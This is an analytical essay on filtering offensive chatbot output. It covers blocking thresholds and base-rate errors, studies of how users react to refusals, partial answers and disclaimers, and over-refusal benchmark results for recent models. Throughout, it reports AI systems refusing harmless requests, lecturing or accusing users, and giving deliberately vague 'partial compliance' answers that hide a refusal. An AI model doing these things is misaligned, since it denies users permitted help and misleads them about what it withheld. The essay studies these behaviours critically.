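These results show that an early chatbot could be filtered without becoming boring. The judges were onlookers, so the results don't establish whether filtering spared users distress. The test also consisted only of attempts to provoke the chatbot, so we can infer little from the 55% figure about how often an ordinary user would have received an offensive reply.

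Resampling seems kinder than blocking because the user still gets an answer, but each new draft is another chance for the classifier to miss something. Suppose the model's drafts are offensive with probability g, and the classifier misses a share m of offensive drafts and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable ones. If its errors are independent and the system keeps trying until a draft passes, the chance that the user sees offensive text is

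gm / [gm + (1 − g)(1 − f)]

With g at 0.3, m at 0.1 and f at 0.01, this comes to 4.1%, whereas blocking the first flagged draft would expose the user to offensive text 3% of the time. The difference grows when the request invites offensive text. If 95% of drafts are offensive, about two thirds of those that pass will be offensive. Limiting the number of attempts and then showing a stock message would avoid most of this added exposure.

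Rewriting suits offensive replies that are otherwise useful, such as a help bot's correct explanation of a refund that includes swearing. It helps less when a reply politely agrees with a bigot, because there are no rude words to remove. It can also spoil a novelist's scene by making a prison guard speak politely, without telling the novelist that the dialogue was changed. Xu and colleagues mention earlier software that turned offensive sentences into innocuous ones, but they didn't test this approach.

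### Setting the threshold

Designers have to decide how likely a reply must be to offend before the system blocks it. Let p be the probability that the reply is offensive, c_offence the cost of showing an offensive reply, and c_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Showing the reply has an expected cost of p × c_offence, while blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_block. Blocking is therefore better when

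p > c_block / (c_block + c_offence)

If missing an offensive reply is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block a reply when the probability that it is offensive is above 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the system should block many replies that are probably fine.

In the earlier invented example, the ordinary user lost 10 points from an offensive reply and 5 from a blocked one, which gives a threshold of 0.33. The novelist lost 1 and 5, which gives 0.83. Even 0.83 is too low for the novelist, because the rule counts no loss from blocking an offensive reply, and the novelist loses 5 points when the filter blocks threats they requested. No threshold can justify blocking those threats, which is one argument for letting users adjust the threshold.

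The rule also requires a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. If Hartmann and colleagues are right about Perspective, a score of 0.1 means only about a 1% chance of toxicity in a conversation where 8% of texts are toxic. To block texts with at least a 10% chance of being toxic, a designer would have to set the score threshold at about 0.56.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

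If offensive text is rare, most of the replies that even an accurate filter blocks will be acceptable. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 replies are offensive, and a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 900 offensive replies and 9,990 acceptable ones, so only about 8% of the replies it blocks are offensive. Someone who reads a hundred replies a week would see an offensive one about every ten weeks without the filter, but the filter would block an acceptable one almost every week.

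Catching all 1,000 offensive replies would raise the share of blocks that are correct to only 9%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%, with 999 needless blocks remaining. That cut can determine whether the filter prevents more harm than it causes. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a needless block, the original filter prevents 8,100 units of harm and causes 9,990, while the improved one prevents the same amount and causes 999.

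In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social media platform, by hand. They found that 2.7% broke the platform's rules, which cover pornography, gore and threats as well as rudeness. They then gave four general-purpose AI models the full written policy. The table compares the models with Bluesky's own moderation system, which combines software and human moderators.

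| System | Share of its flags that were right | Share of unsafe posts it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

Gemini's figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the safe posts, but this was enough to make almost half of its flags wrong. If offensive text were as rare as in the invented example and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of its flags would be right. Bluesky's system flagged no safe posts but missed most of the unsafe ones. These percentages are rough because the sample had only about 27 unsafe posts.

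The models improved when they received detailed rules with exceptions in addition to the names of the forbidden categories. Majumdar and colleagues report that this roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Unlike BlenderBot's classifiers, these models needed no training on labelled examples, so a designer can change what they block by editing the policy. Llama Guard, a specialised safety classifier, did much worse than the general model it was based on, with an F1 of 0.14 against 0.44.

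### Less exposure does not guarantee less distress

*Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on real chatbot users. The researchers, who worked for the chatbot app company Chai Research, gave five chatbots to separate groups of new users and counted how many returned after 30 days. The fairest comparison is between the same model with and without a moderation layer. Retention was 27.6% higher than the baseline chatbot's without the layer and 34.5% higher with it, so about 5% more users returned with the layer than without it. With the layer, a classifier's average safety score for the replies rose from 45.7% to 62.2%.

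The most heavily filtered chatbot, with a safety score of 70.2%, kept fewer users, at 20.6% above the baseline. Lu and colleagues conclude that moderate filtering works best. But they trained this chatbot only on users' suggested corrections that passed a filter, and the others on all the corrections, so it may have done worse because it had less training data. They do not report group sizes or a margin of error. They also describe the moderation layer as rejecting "user responses", so it may have screened users' messages instead of the chatbot's. Since people return to a chatbot for many reasons, the result is at best weak evidence that filtering reduced distress.

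Experiments on social media have measured wellbeing more directly. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in 2022 to install a browser extension. For a random half of them, the extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 for toxicity. Over six weeks it hid 6.6% of what these users would have seen, and the rest was on average 73% less toxic than what the control group saw.

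The users noticed no gap because other posts moved up to fill it, but they spent 9% less time on Facebook and 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, where the extension hid nothing. The toxicity of their own posts on Facebook and Twitter fell by at least a quarter. The experiment found no significant change in wellbeing, but only about half the participants answered that survey, so it could have missed a modest effect.

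In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), 664 people used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. They filled in standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression before and after six weeks. Hiding toxic posts made their symptoms worse by 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Another group, whose extension hid randomly chosen posts at the same rate, showed no such change, so the disruption to the feed did not cause the effect.

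Loneliness rose even more, by 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people also learn from toxic posts what their friends are arguing about, and that hiding these posts removes companionship as well as hostility. Differences between platforms fit this explanation. Symptoms rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who mostly used Facebook and 0.21 among those who mostly used X, but only 0.01 among heavy Reddit users, who mainly follow topics rather than people they know.

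If loneliness explains the result, the result should apply only weakly to most chatbots. A help bot's insult contains no news about the user's friends, so blocking it removes nothing of social value. Companion chatbots are harder to judge, because some users treat them as friends and may find a filtered chatbot cold. The experiment also began with people who had chosen their feeds, whereas many offensive chatbot replies are ones users didn't ask for. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that chatbot filters damage mental health, though it is good evidence that less exposure doesn't necessarily improve it.

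Toxic posts can still be unpleasant to read. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 participants, in which seeing hostile partisan posts immediately increased anger and sadness. Short surveys placed in the feed could record feelings that a questionnaire six weeks later would miss. A post can briefly upset someone even if the feed as a whole makes them feel less alone. In a six-month experiment described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), changing the order and content of people's feeds had no effect on wellbeing, and users reported more negative experiences. Those changes were meant to reduce political polarisation, so the experiment is a less direct test of filtering.

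Filtering may also change how people judge what remains. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people posts from an invented social platform and found that those who saw only positive content rated it as more hostile than did those who saw a mixture. This resembles Simpson's conjecture that regulating offence makes people more easily offended, though the experiment measured judgements of hostility, not distress.

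Readers also respond differently to hatred and profanity. In an online experiment with 4,120 people, run by the 2022 study's team, some participants saw a hateful post without swearing and others saw a profane post without hate. People found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read others like it. They found the profane post more entertaining than a similar neutral one and didn't ask for more money. Participants who saw more toxic posts were also 18% more likely to open the comments, so curiosity can draw people towards text they dislike. A filter that reacts strongly to swearing, as the classifier in the 2022 study tended to, will therefore remove some text that readers enjoy. A designer could set a higher threshold for profanity than for hatred, because missing profanity does less harm.

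### Whose text filters wrongly block

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable replies for one user in twenty and 0.5% for everyone else. The average is just under 1%, about the same as in the base-rate example. In the Bluesky test, all four models wrongly flagged some of the random posts, but none flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified news, science and government organisations. Such filters are therefore unlikely to wrongly flag people who write like institutions.

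Filters can mistake reclaimed slurs for insults. A group may adopt a word that others use to insult it, so the same word is hostile from a stranger and affectionate between friends. A blocklist can't distinguish these uses. A classifier might, but if most of its training examples came from hostile speakers, or were labelled by raters who didn't know the friendly use, it will learn to treat the word itself as a sign of offence. A lesbian user who asks a companion chatbot to use the word she uses for herself may then get a stock apology.

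For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists access to two OpenAI models, the chatbot GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, for five weeks. One lesbian artist asked for pictures of "a queer person" and got mostly masculine people in rainbow clothing. She labelled two exceptions "Finally!!! some dykes". A filter with that word on its list would have blocked her happy comment just as it would an insult.

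The artists' complaints about text were mostly about sexual content. One of them asked GPT-4 for homoerotic poetry and got old-fashioned romantic verse, which he compared to the work of "the most closeted poet I've ever read". When he asked for something more explicit, it refused. He thought this mattered because erotic poetry can teach people things they won't learn from the dominant culture. Although restrictions on sexual content apply to everyone, people who have few other places to find themselves described lose more from them.

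DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts, or 19%. In Taylor and colleagues' statistical model, "female", "lgbtqia" and "multigender" were among the words associated with rejection, while "male" was associated with acceptance. The artists had also reported more trouble generating pictures of women. However, one artist wrote a third of all the prompts, and many of the artists were deliberately looking for the system's limits. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more often the system rejected queer artists than other people. It was also about images, and both image models are now old.

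Other research suggests that the problem begins in the training data. Taylor and colleagues cite a study which found that the filter for a common training dataset had disproportionately removed documents in African American English and documents about LGBTQ+ identities. A model trained on the remaining documents would have fewer examples of how these groups talk about themselves. Taylor and colleagues also cite research on comedians, which found that chatbot moderation suppressed jokes that members of marginalised groups made about their own lives.

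Filters can also miss more insults against these same users, since a panel of raters may include nobody who recognises a coded insult against their group. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these insults but block still more of the group's own conversation, and raising it would do the reverse. A better classifier would need to account for how the group uses its words and whether the user asked for them. Detailed rules are a good place to start because they take little effort to write. The exceptions in Bluesky's policy helped general-purpose models flag fewer harmless posts, and a designer could write similar exceptions for reclaimed words. The designer would have to count false positives separately for the people who use those words to find out whether the exceptions worked.

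## How users react to refusals, partial answers and disclaimers

When a filter withholds a reply, whatever the user sees instead can also frustrate or distress them. The novelist who asks for a prison guard's taunts might get a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", or a partial answer that makes general remarks about cruelty in prisons, with no taunts and no sign that the chatbot has declined. A more permissive system would write the scene and attach a disclaimer. In the formula for expected harm, the effects of the substitute reply belong to b, the loss from withholding useful content. Much of b is lost usefulness, but some may be distress, which researchers can measure on the same scale as the distress an offensive reply causes (d).

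### Ratings of five kinds of reply

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested such substitutes on 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four mock chatbots, one each for dangerous or sensitive topics, offensive language, false information and private information. With each chatbot, they chose two of five topics, sent a prepared question on each and rated the replies. This produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

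The researchers wrote neutral questions and assigned participants innocent or malicious motives for asking them. One question in the offensive language category asked for classic jokes. In the innocent version, the participant was a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and in the malicious version, they wanted jokes to use against certain groups. Each participant played one innocent and one malicious role with each chatbot. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the innocent requests and withheld answers to the malicious ones. For the rest, they did the reverse.

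Each participant therefore saw four full answers and four replies that withheld something in different ways. A direct refusal declined without elaborating, and an explained refusal gave a reason. A redirection declined but offered information on a safer, related subject. Partial compliance didn't decline but avoided answering the question directly.

Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several scales, including frustration (feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed) and disturbance (feeling "personally bothered, hurt, or distressed"). The averages below come from adding each estimated effect to the average for a full answer.

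| Reply | Frustration | Disturbance | Satisfaction | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 1.88 | 5.52 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 3.41 | 2.14 | 4.11 | 4.41 |
| Redirection | 4.57 | 2.98 | 2.78 | 3.58 |
| Explained refusal | 4.61 | 3.08 | 2.84 | 4.25 |
| Direct refusal | 5.15 | 3.46 | 2.07 | 2.72 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and disturbance by 1.58, while partial compliance raised them by 1.11 and 0.26. Partial compliance also lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explaining a refusal helped less, reducing frustration by about half a point and disturbance by slightly less.

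Refusals frustrated participants more than they disturbed them, so a reply that disappoints users doesn't necessarily harm them. Even after a direct refusal, average disturbance stayed below the scale's midpoint, while frustration rose well above it. How fully participants thought a reply complied, whether they thought it matched their expectations, and the motive they had been given together accounted for 78% of the variation in satisfaction but only 13% of the variation in disturbance.

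The participants were acting, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in role. Someone who only pretends to need a list of jokes loses nothing when a chatbot withholds it, so real users might mind more. The estimates also pool all four categories, mixing requests for hip-hop lyrics with questions about lighting a fire without matches. Most importantly, the researchers screened every reply to make sure it was harmless, so the experiment measured the distress caused by withholding an answer but not the distress that withholding an offensive one might prevent.

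### When a refusal disturbs more than it protects

These results change the earlier rule for setting a filter's threshold, which assumed that blocking an offensive reply costs the user nothing. If a refusal is disturbing whatever the withheld text contained, the filter has to prevent more disturbance than the refusal causes. With p again as the probability that a reply is offensive, let D be the extra disturbance from reading an offensive reply and R the extra disturbance from the substitute. Withholding the reply reduces disturbance only if p × D is greater than R, or

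p > R / D

Zheng and colleagues didn't measure D, the disturbance an offensive reply adds. Full answers averaged 1.88 on a scale that stops at 7, so D could be at most 5.12 points. At that maximum, a direct refusal would reduce disturbance only if the reply had at least a 31% chance of being offensive (1.58 / 5.12). For partial compliance, the threshold is 5% (0.26 / 5.12). If D were 2 points, the thresholds would be 79% and 13%.

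These thresholds have all the weaknesses of the role-playing experiment they come from, and they don't account for usefulness. Still, they suggest that a designer who can offer a gentler substitute can use a stricter filter. They don't apply when the user never notices the filter, because the user then sees no refusal to resent. This happens, for example, when a help bot drafts an insult and the system replaces it with a polite answer about refunds.

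### Votes for and against refusals

Real users with their own requests also dislike refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed votes from 49,938 single-prompt comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two language models and choose the better reply or declare a tie.

Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which agreed with the hand labels on 88% of a test set. The classifier separated refusals from disclaimers. It also separated ethical refusals, based on safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, such as a reply that the model can't look up today's gold price.

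| Reply | Number | Won overall | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 4% |

Because of ties, even normal replies won only about a third of their contests. Ethical disclaimers did slightly better overall than normal replies, but partly because they often faced refusals. Pasch therefore also estimated the effect of each kind of reply after accounting for the models involved, the opponent's reply, and each reply's length and how closely it matched the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and an ethical disclaimer by about 7. A 37-point drop from an average of 36% is impossible, but Pasch's simple linear model can produce such an estimate. In the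 raw results, which are easier to interpret, an ethical refusal beat a normal reply one time in 25.

Users penalized a model less for a disclaimer than for a refusal, and only a little if it then did what they had asked. Adding a disclaimer to the novelist's scene would therefore probably lose the designer little goodwill. But it would leave the taunts in place, and we can't tell from the votes whether it would make them less upsetting.

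About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of contests on these prompts, compared with 11% on flagged ones. The 70% figure suggests that many users had no reason to expect a refusal, but it doesn't measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), because the tool can miss offensive ones.

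Users' tolerance of refusals also depended on the subject. Refusals won 17% of contests when the tool had flagged the prompt for hate, but only 5% when it had flagged sexual or violent content. These figures are rough because they include only 41 hateful prompts and 42 sexual ones. They are consistent with the complaints of the queer artists Taylor and colleagues studied, who objected mainly to limits on sexual writing.

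Longer ethical refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 9 more wins per hundred contests, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt was associated with 1.6 more. Users may have valued the explanations and alternatives that a longer refusal can include. But Pasch also cites evidence that raters favour long replies in general, so users may have chosen some of these refusals just because they were longer.

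### Why preference is not harm

Chatbot Arena's votes show which responses users preferred but don't measure distress. Its visitors came to compare models, so they may have been less attached to any one chatbot than companion app users are. The models they compared are also several generations old, and newer models word their refusals differently.

Satisfaction ratings can also favor a reply that misleads the user. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a chatbot's true and false replies to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health and finance. The chatbot declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. These refusals expressed uncertainty, though,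 and did not concern offensive text.

The same experiment tested how much explaining a refusal improves users' satisfaction with it. When the chatbot declined only two questions, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it declined four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. If this also holds when chatbots refuse because content is offensive, explanations will help least with the strictest filters, because they refuse most often.

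A more troubling objection is that users also like it when a chatbot helps with something malicious. In estimates published by Zheng and colleagues, satisfaction was only 0.33 points lower when a malicious request got a full answer than when an innocent one did. It was 3.28 points lower when the malicious request met a direct refusal. Participants even rated the full answer as more ethically appropriate than the refusal. Someone collecting jokes to belittle a group isn't harmed by receiving them, though members of the group may be. Users' approval therefore can't settle which requests a chatbot should refuse.

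The objection is weaker against this experiment than it seems, because the questions were neutral and the answers harmless. A list of classic jokes is the same whoever asks for it, and participants could reasonably have thought there was nothing to refuse. The objection is also about when to withhold an answer, while the ratings compare ways of withholding one. In that comparison, the result was the same for malicious and innocent roles. Partial compliance left satisfaction 1.58 points below the baseline, about half the drop from a direct refusal.

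Zheng and colleagues' estimates show that direct refusals upset people in innocent roles more than people in malicious ones. When all the terms that apply to each group are added, a direct refusal raised frustration 3.27 points above the baseline for innocent requests and 2.78 points for malicious ones. It raised disturbance by 1.82 and 1.52 points, respectively. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals.

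### Whether vague answers are candid

One drawback of partial compliance is that it hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and say it creates an illusion of compliance. A novelist who asks for taunts and receives a weak scene may conclude that the model writes badly and waste an hour rewording the request. After an open refusal, they would know to try another tool or write the taunts themselves.

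The ratings can't resolve this objection, because people can't rate a reply lower for concealment they haven't noticed. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal (4.41 against 4.25), although only the explained refusal made clear that the chatbot was withholding something. Each participant also saw only one such reply.

People who repeatedly get vague answers may learn to recognise them. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who used chatbots for mental health support. One woman said that soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, can feel gentler to newcomers, but that for regular users they are "camouflaged" and make it harder to work out what is going on. She preferred blunt refusals because she could tell when she had triggered one. This is only one user's account, but it describes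 a drawback that an experiment with one vague reply per person would miss.

A chatbot could partially comply without hiding the omission by providing what it can and adding a sentence such as "I've left out the slurs." Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. Their redirections were open about declining and scored much worse than partial compliance, but they also changed the subject, so the loss of relevant content may explain the gap. Pasch's findings on disclaimers indirectly support this approach, since users barely penalised an open statement of concern when the reply still attempted the task. If users mind missing content more than being told about it, disclosing the omission should bother them little.

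### Wording that accuses or lectures

When a chatbot refuses openly, the reason it gives can imply something about the user. Linguists call refusals face-threatening, meaning that they challenge how the person asking wants to be seen. People usually soften a refusal by apologising, hedging or explaining before they say no. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same by classifying 16 models' replies to 200 harmful prompts. The models refused 77% of the time and gave four kinds of reason.

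| Reason given | Example | Share of refusals | What it implies about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | 70% | The request was wrong |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% | Left to the user to guess |
| Policy | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | 6% | Nothing; the limit lies in the system's rules |
| Inability | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | 1% | Nothing; the limit lies in the system's abilities |

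A refusal counts as an accusation when it calls the request itself harmful, inappropriate or illegal. It counts as a lecture when it recommends a morally better course, such as an honest conversation instead of manipulation, or states a principle such as "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect." Li and colleagues found that accusations and moral recommendations were common and softening was rare. No model hedged, and only 3% of refusals gave an explanation before the "no." About 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm expressed a negative view of the request, the lowest rate for any group of subjects.

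Expressions of concern can also sound accusatory. When asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, an older Claude model declined and suggested professional help for anyone having thoughts about harming others. That reply might suit someone planning an attack, but it would imply to a thriller writer that their research looks like a sign of a psychological problem.

Refusals have also become less apologetic. More than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models included an apology in early 2024, compared with between 0 and 4% in early 2026. Other changes may benefit users. Across all the models, 39% of refusals also offered substantive, safer help, which is more than the bare refusals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment offered.

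The classification describes the models' responses, not users' reactions to them, so it can't show that an accusing refusal distresses anyone. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels matched human ones well for accusations (a kappa of 0.79) but less well for moral recommendations (0.59). The prompts were also chosen to be harmful, and models may be more polite to users with a legitimate purpose, such as novelists.

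Even so, the classification suggests why explanations helped so little in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The explained refusals were modelled on one that warned of enabling "harmful activities", which casts suspicion on the user. A refusal that cited the company's rules would explain just as much without blaming the user, but such refusals are rare in practice and the experiment did not test them separately.

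### Refusals during emotional distress

The clearest accounts of distress caused by refusals come from people who were already upset. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. The woman who disliked soft refusals said that the first blunt refusals she received had made her feel shame. When a man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt insulted and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had disclosed. Another man became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject, and said he felt he was "losing a friend".

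That last user later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital. Users and professionals in the survey also rated a set of refusals more favorably for their long-term effect than for their short-term effect, with averages of 4.07 and 3.49 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. A questionnaire given immediately after a refusal could therefore overstate its lasting harm. But the respondents were judging written scenarios, mostly taken from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so their ratings are opinions about distress rather than measurements of it.

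For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most valued the chatbot as a safe place to express emotion, but most also said its safety measures had disrupted this. An 18-year-old described being rejected after showing strong emotion: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". A man whose message was flagged began avoiding certain subjects. A woman explained that a crisis line had already failed to help her, but the chatbot kept telling her to talk to a professional.

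Repeating a refusal word for word seems to make matters worse. According to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), it creates an "interactional dead end", in which the user either escalates or leaves. This is a particular risk for filters with a single stock message, because the system will show it again each time the user rephrases.

These interviews show that refusals can cause distress, but not how often. The participants volunteered, and people with strong feelings about refusals may have been more likely to do so. The chatbots Siddals and colleagues asked about are also old. Most of the refusals concerned medical advice, crises or self-harm, where a chatbot that didn't refuse might have given dangerous advice rather than an insult. Tang and colleagues left romantic and sexual role-play out of their scenarios, although a companion chatbot's filter is most likely to block those requests.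 The users Siddals and colleagues interviewed wanted safety measures improved, not removed. The professionals in the other study mostly supported referring people to human care, though one warned that a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this distress "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and propose a gentler procedure. The chatbot would state its limits before any sensitive subject came up. If it later had to decline, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the rule in plain language and offer at least two next steps. It would also make clear that the user was not at fault, with a line such as "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." The proposal borrows from psychotherapy, where ending treatment without preparation counts as abandonment. Ni and Yang present it as a hypothesis,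 and the only case they describe in detail is an anonymous social media post.

Tang and colleagues' advice to keep a warm voice throughout the refusal is their most doubtful recommendation. The user who preferred blunt refusals complained that soft ones pollute "the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". Tang and colleagues also argue that refusals hurt largely because the chatbot's earlier friendliness led people to expect unlimited support. If so, a still friendlier refusal could renew that expectation, and the next refusal would disappoint users again. Stating the limits at the start has broader support, since both the users and the professionals they interviewed asked for it. Unlike a content warning, such a statement need not make users uneasy about disturbing text to come, because it describes what the chatbot won't do.

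A chatbot that takes the blame for a refusal can also mislead the user. One user liked how Replika declined by saying it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". This wording doesn't accuse the user, but if the company has banned the topic, it is false and encourages the user to try again later. Ni and Yang's line about the chatbot's design avoids blaming the user without making a false claim.

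### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured how much distress the withheld text would have caused. To find out, researchers could take one set of offensive replies and randomly assign users to see a refusal, partial compliance, the reply with a disclaimer, or the reply alone. They could then ask everyone the same questions about distress, immediately and again some days later. No such experiment appears among computer science preprints, though psychologists or chatbot companies may have run one.

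*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports the closest match, a test of filtering on a social network. In one of its two trials, Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, randomly assigned about 100,000 users either to a filter meant to hide all offensive comments or to no filter. The filter cut views of such comments by only 12%. It had no detectable effect on how much people read, posted or reacted, or on how many offensive comments they wrote. These outcomes measure exposure and behaviour, so they don't measure whether the filter reduced distress. Hiding a comment from a feed also doesn't show the reader a refusal, as blocking a chatbot's reply does.

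## How the limits of a restriction affect usefulness

Over-refusal is when a chatbot refuses a harmless request that it should answer, often because the request resembles a harmful one. For example, a chatbot that won't explain how to blow up a house might also refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon. Refusing the balloon question adds to b, the loss from withholding useful content, without benefiting the user, because there was no offensive text to avoid.

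### Testing models on harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model safe requests that sound alarming and counting how many it refuses. *XSTest* (2023) introduced the best-known collection, 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. Models of the time did badly on it. One version of Meta's Llama 2 wouldn't say how to blow up a balloon, smash a ball or hammer in a tack, and dismissed the questions as "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to words like "blow up" rather than to what the user wants.

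A later collection, OR-Bench, has 80,000 harmless prompts that software generated to look toxic. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench's developers tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

A model could score perfectly on either collection by never refusing anything, so researchers usually test it on harmful prompts too. Youden's J combines the two results:

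J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. A perfect model scores 1.

### Rates in 2026

The original XSTest scores are now out of date. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused in three collections of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT.

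| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals the model wrote | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked requests | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
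| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

XSTest is nearly useless for comparing these models, since even the worst score amounts to only seven false refusals. Developers have had three years to train their models to answer questions like these. The newer collections still produce many false refusals, and they show that a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate was 2.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the harmful prompts, but 19 points lower on the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard.

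Opus 5 has two rows because a separate classifier stops some requests before or while the model answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for about three quarters of all refusals. Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model, which is consistent with the replies the model wrote itself. But users get no answer whether the model or the classifier refuses, so they have little reason to care which one did.

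Repeating a refused harmless prompt seldom got an answer. Jordan sent each one four more times, and by the main count only 2% to 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mixture of answers and refusals. Looser counts raised this to as much as a third.

These rates don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a false refusal, because researchers wrote or selected the prompts to provoke one. They also combine many subjects, so a designer can't use them to estimate how often models refuse harmless requests that involve offensive language.

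### Offensive text and dangerous information

The highest refusal rates reported in 2026 were unrelated to offensive content. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and the older Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. More than 99% of the Claude models' refusals cited restrictions on "violative cyber content". *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of a test on diagnosing rare diseases, giving only six responses, while three other models refused none of the cases.

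Anthropic knowingly accepts some loss of usefulness. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable at hacking, Anthropic says the model's classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic found that on cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused harmless requests more often.

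A wide safety margin is easier to defend for dangerous information than for offensive text. Instructions for a weapon can lead to the deaths of people outside the conversation, so the user's consent doesn't settle whether to provide them, and a very low threshold for blocking can be justified even if it blocks some harmless requests. An offensive reply mainly affects the person who reads it, so refusing to write taunts that a novelist asked for protects nobody. Abuse that a user plans to send to someone else falls between these cases because it has a victim outside the conversation but is rarely catastrophic.

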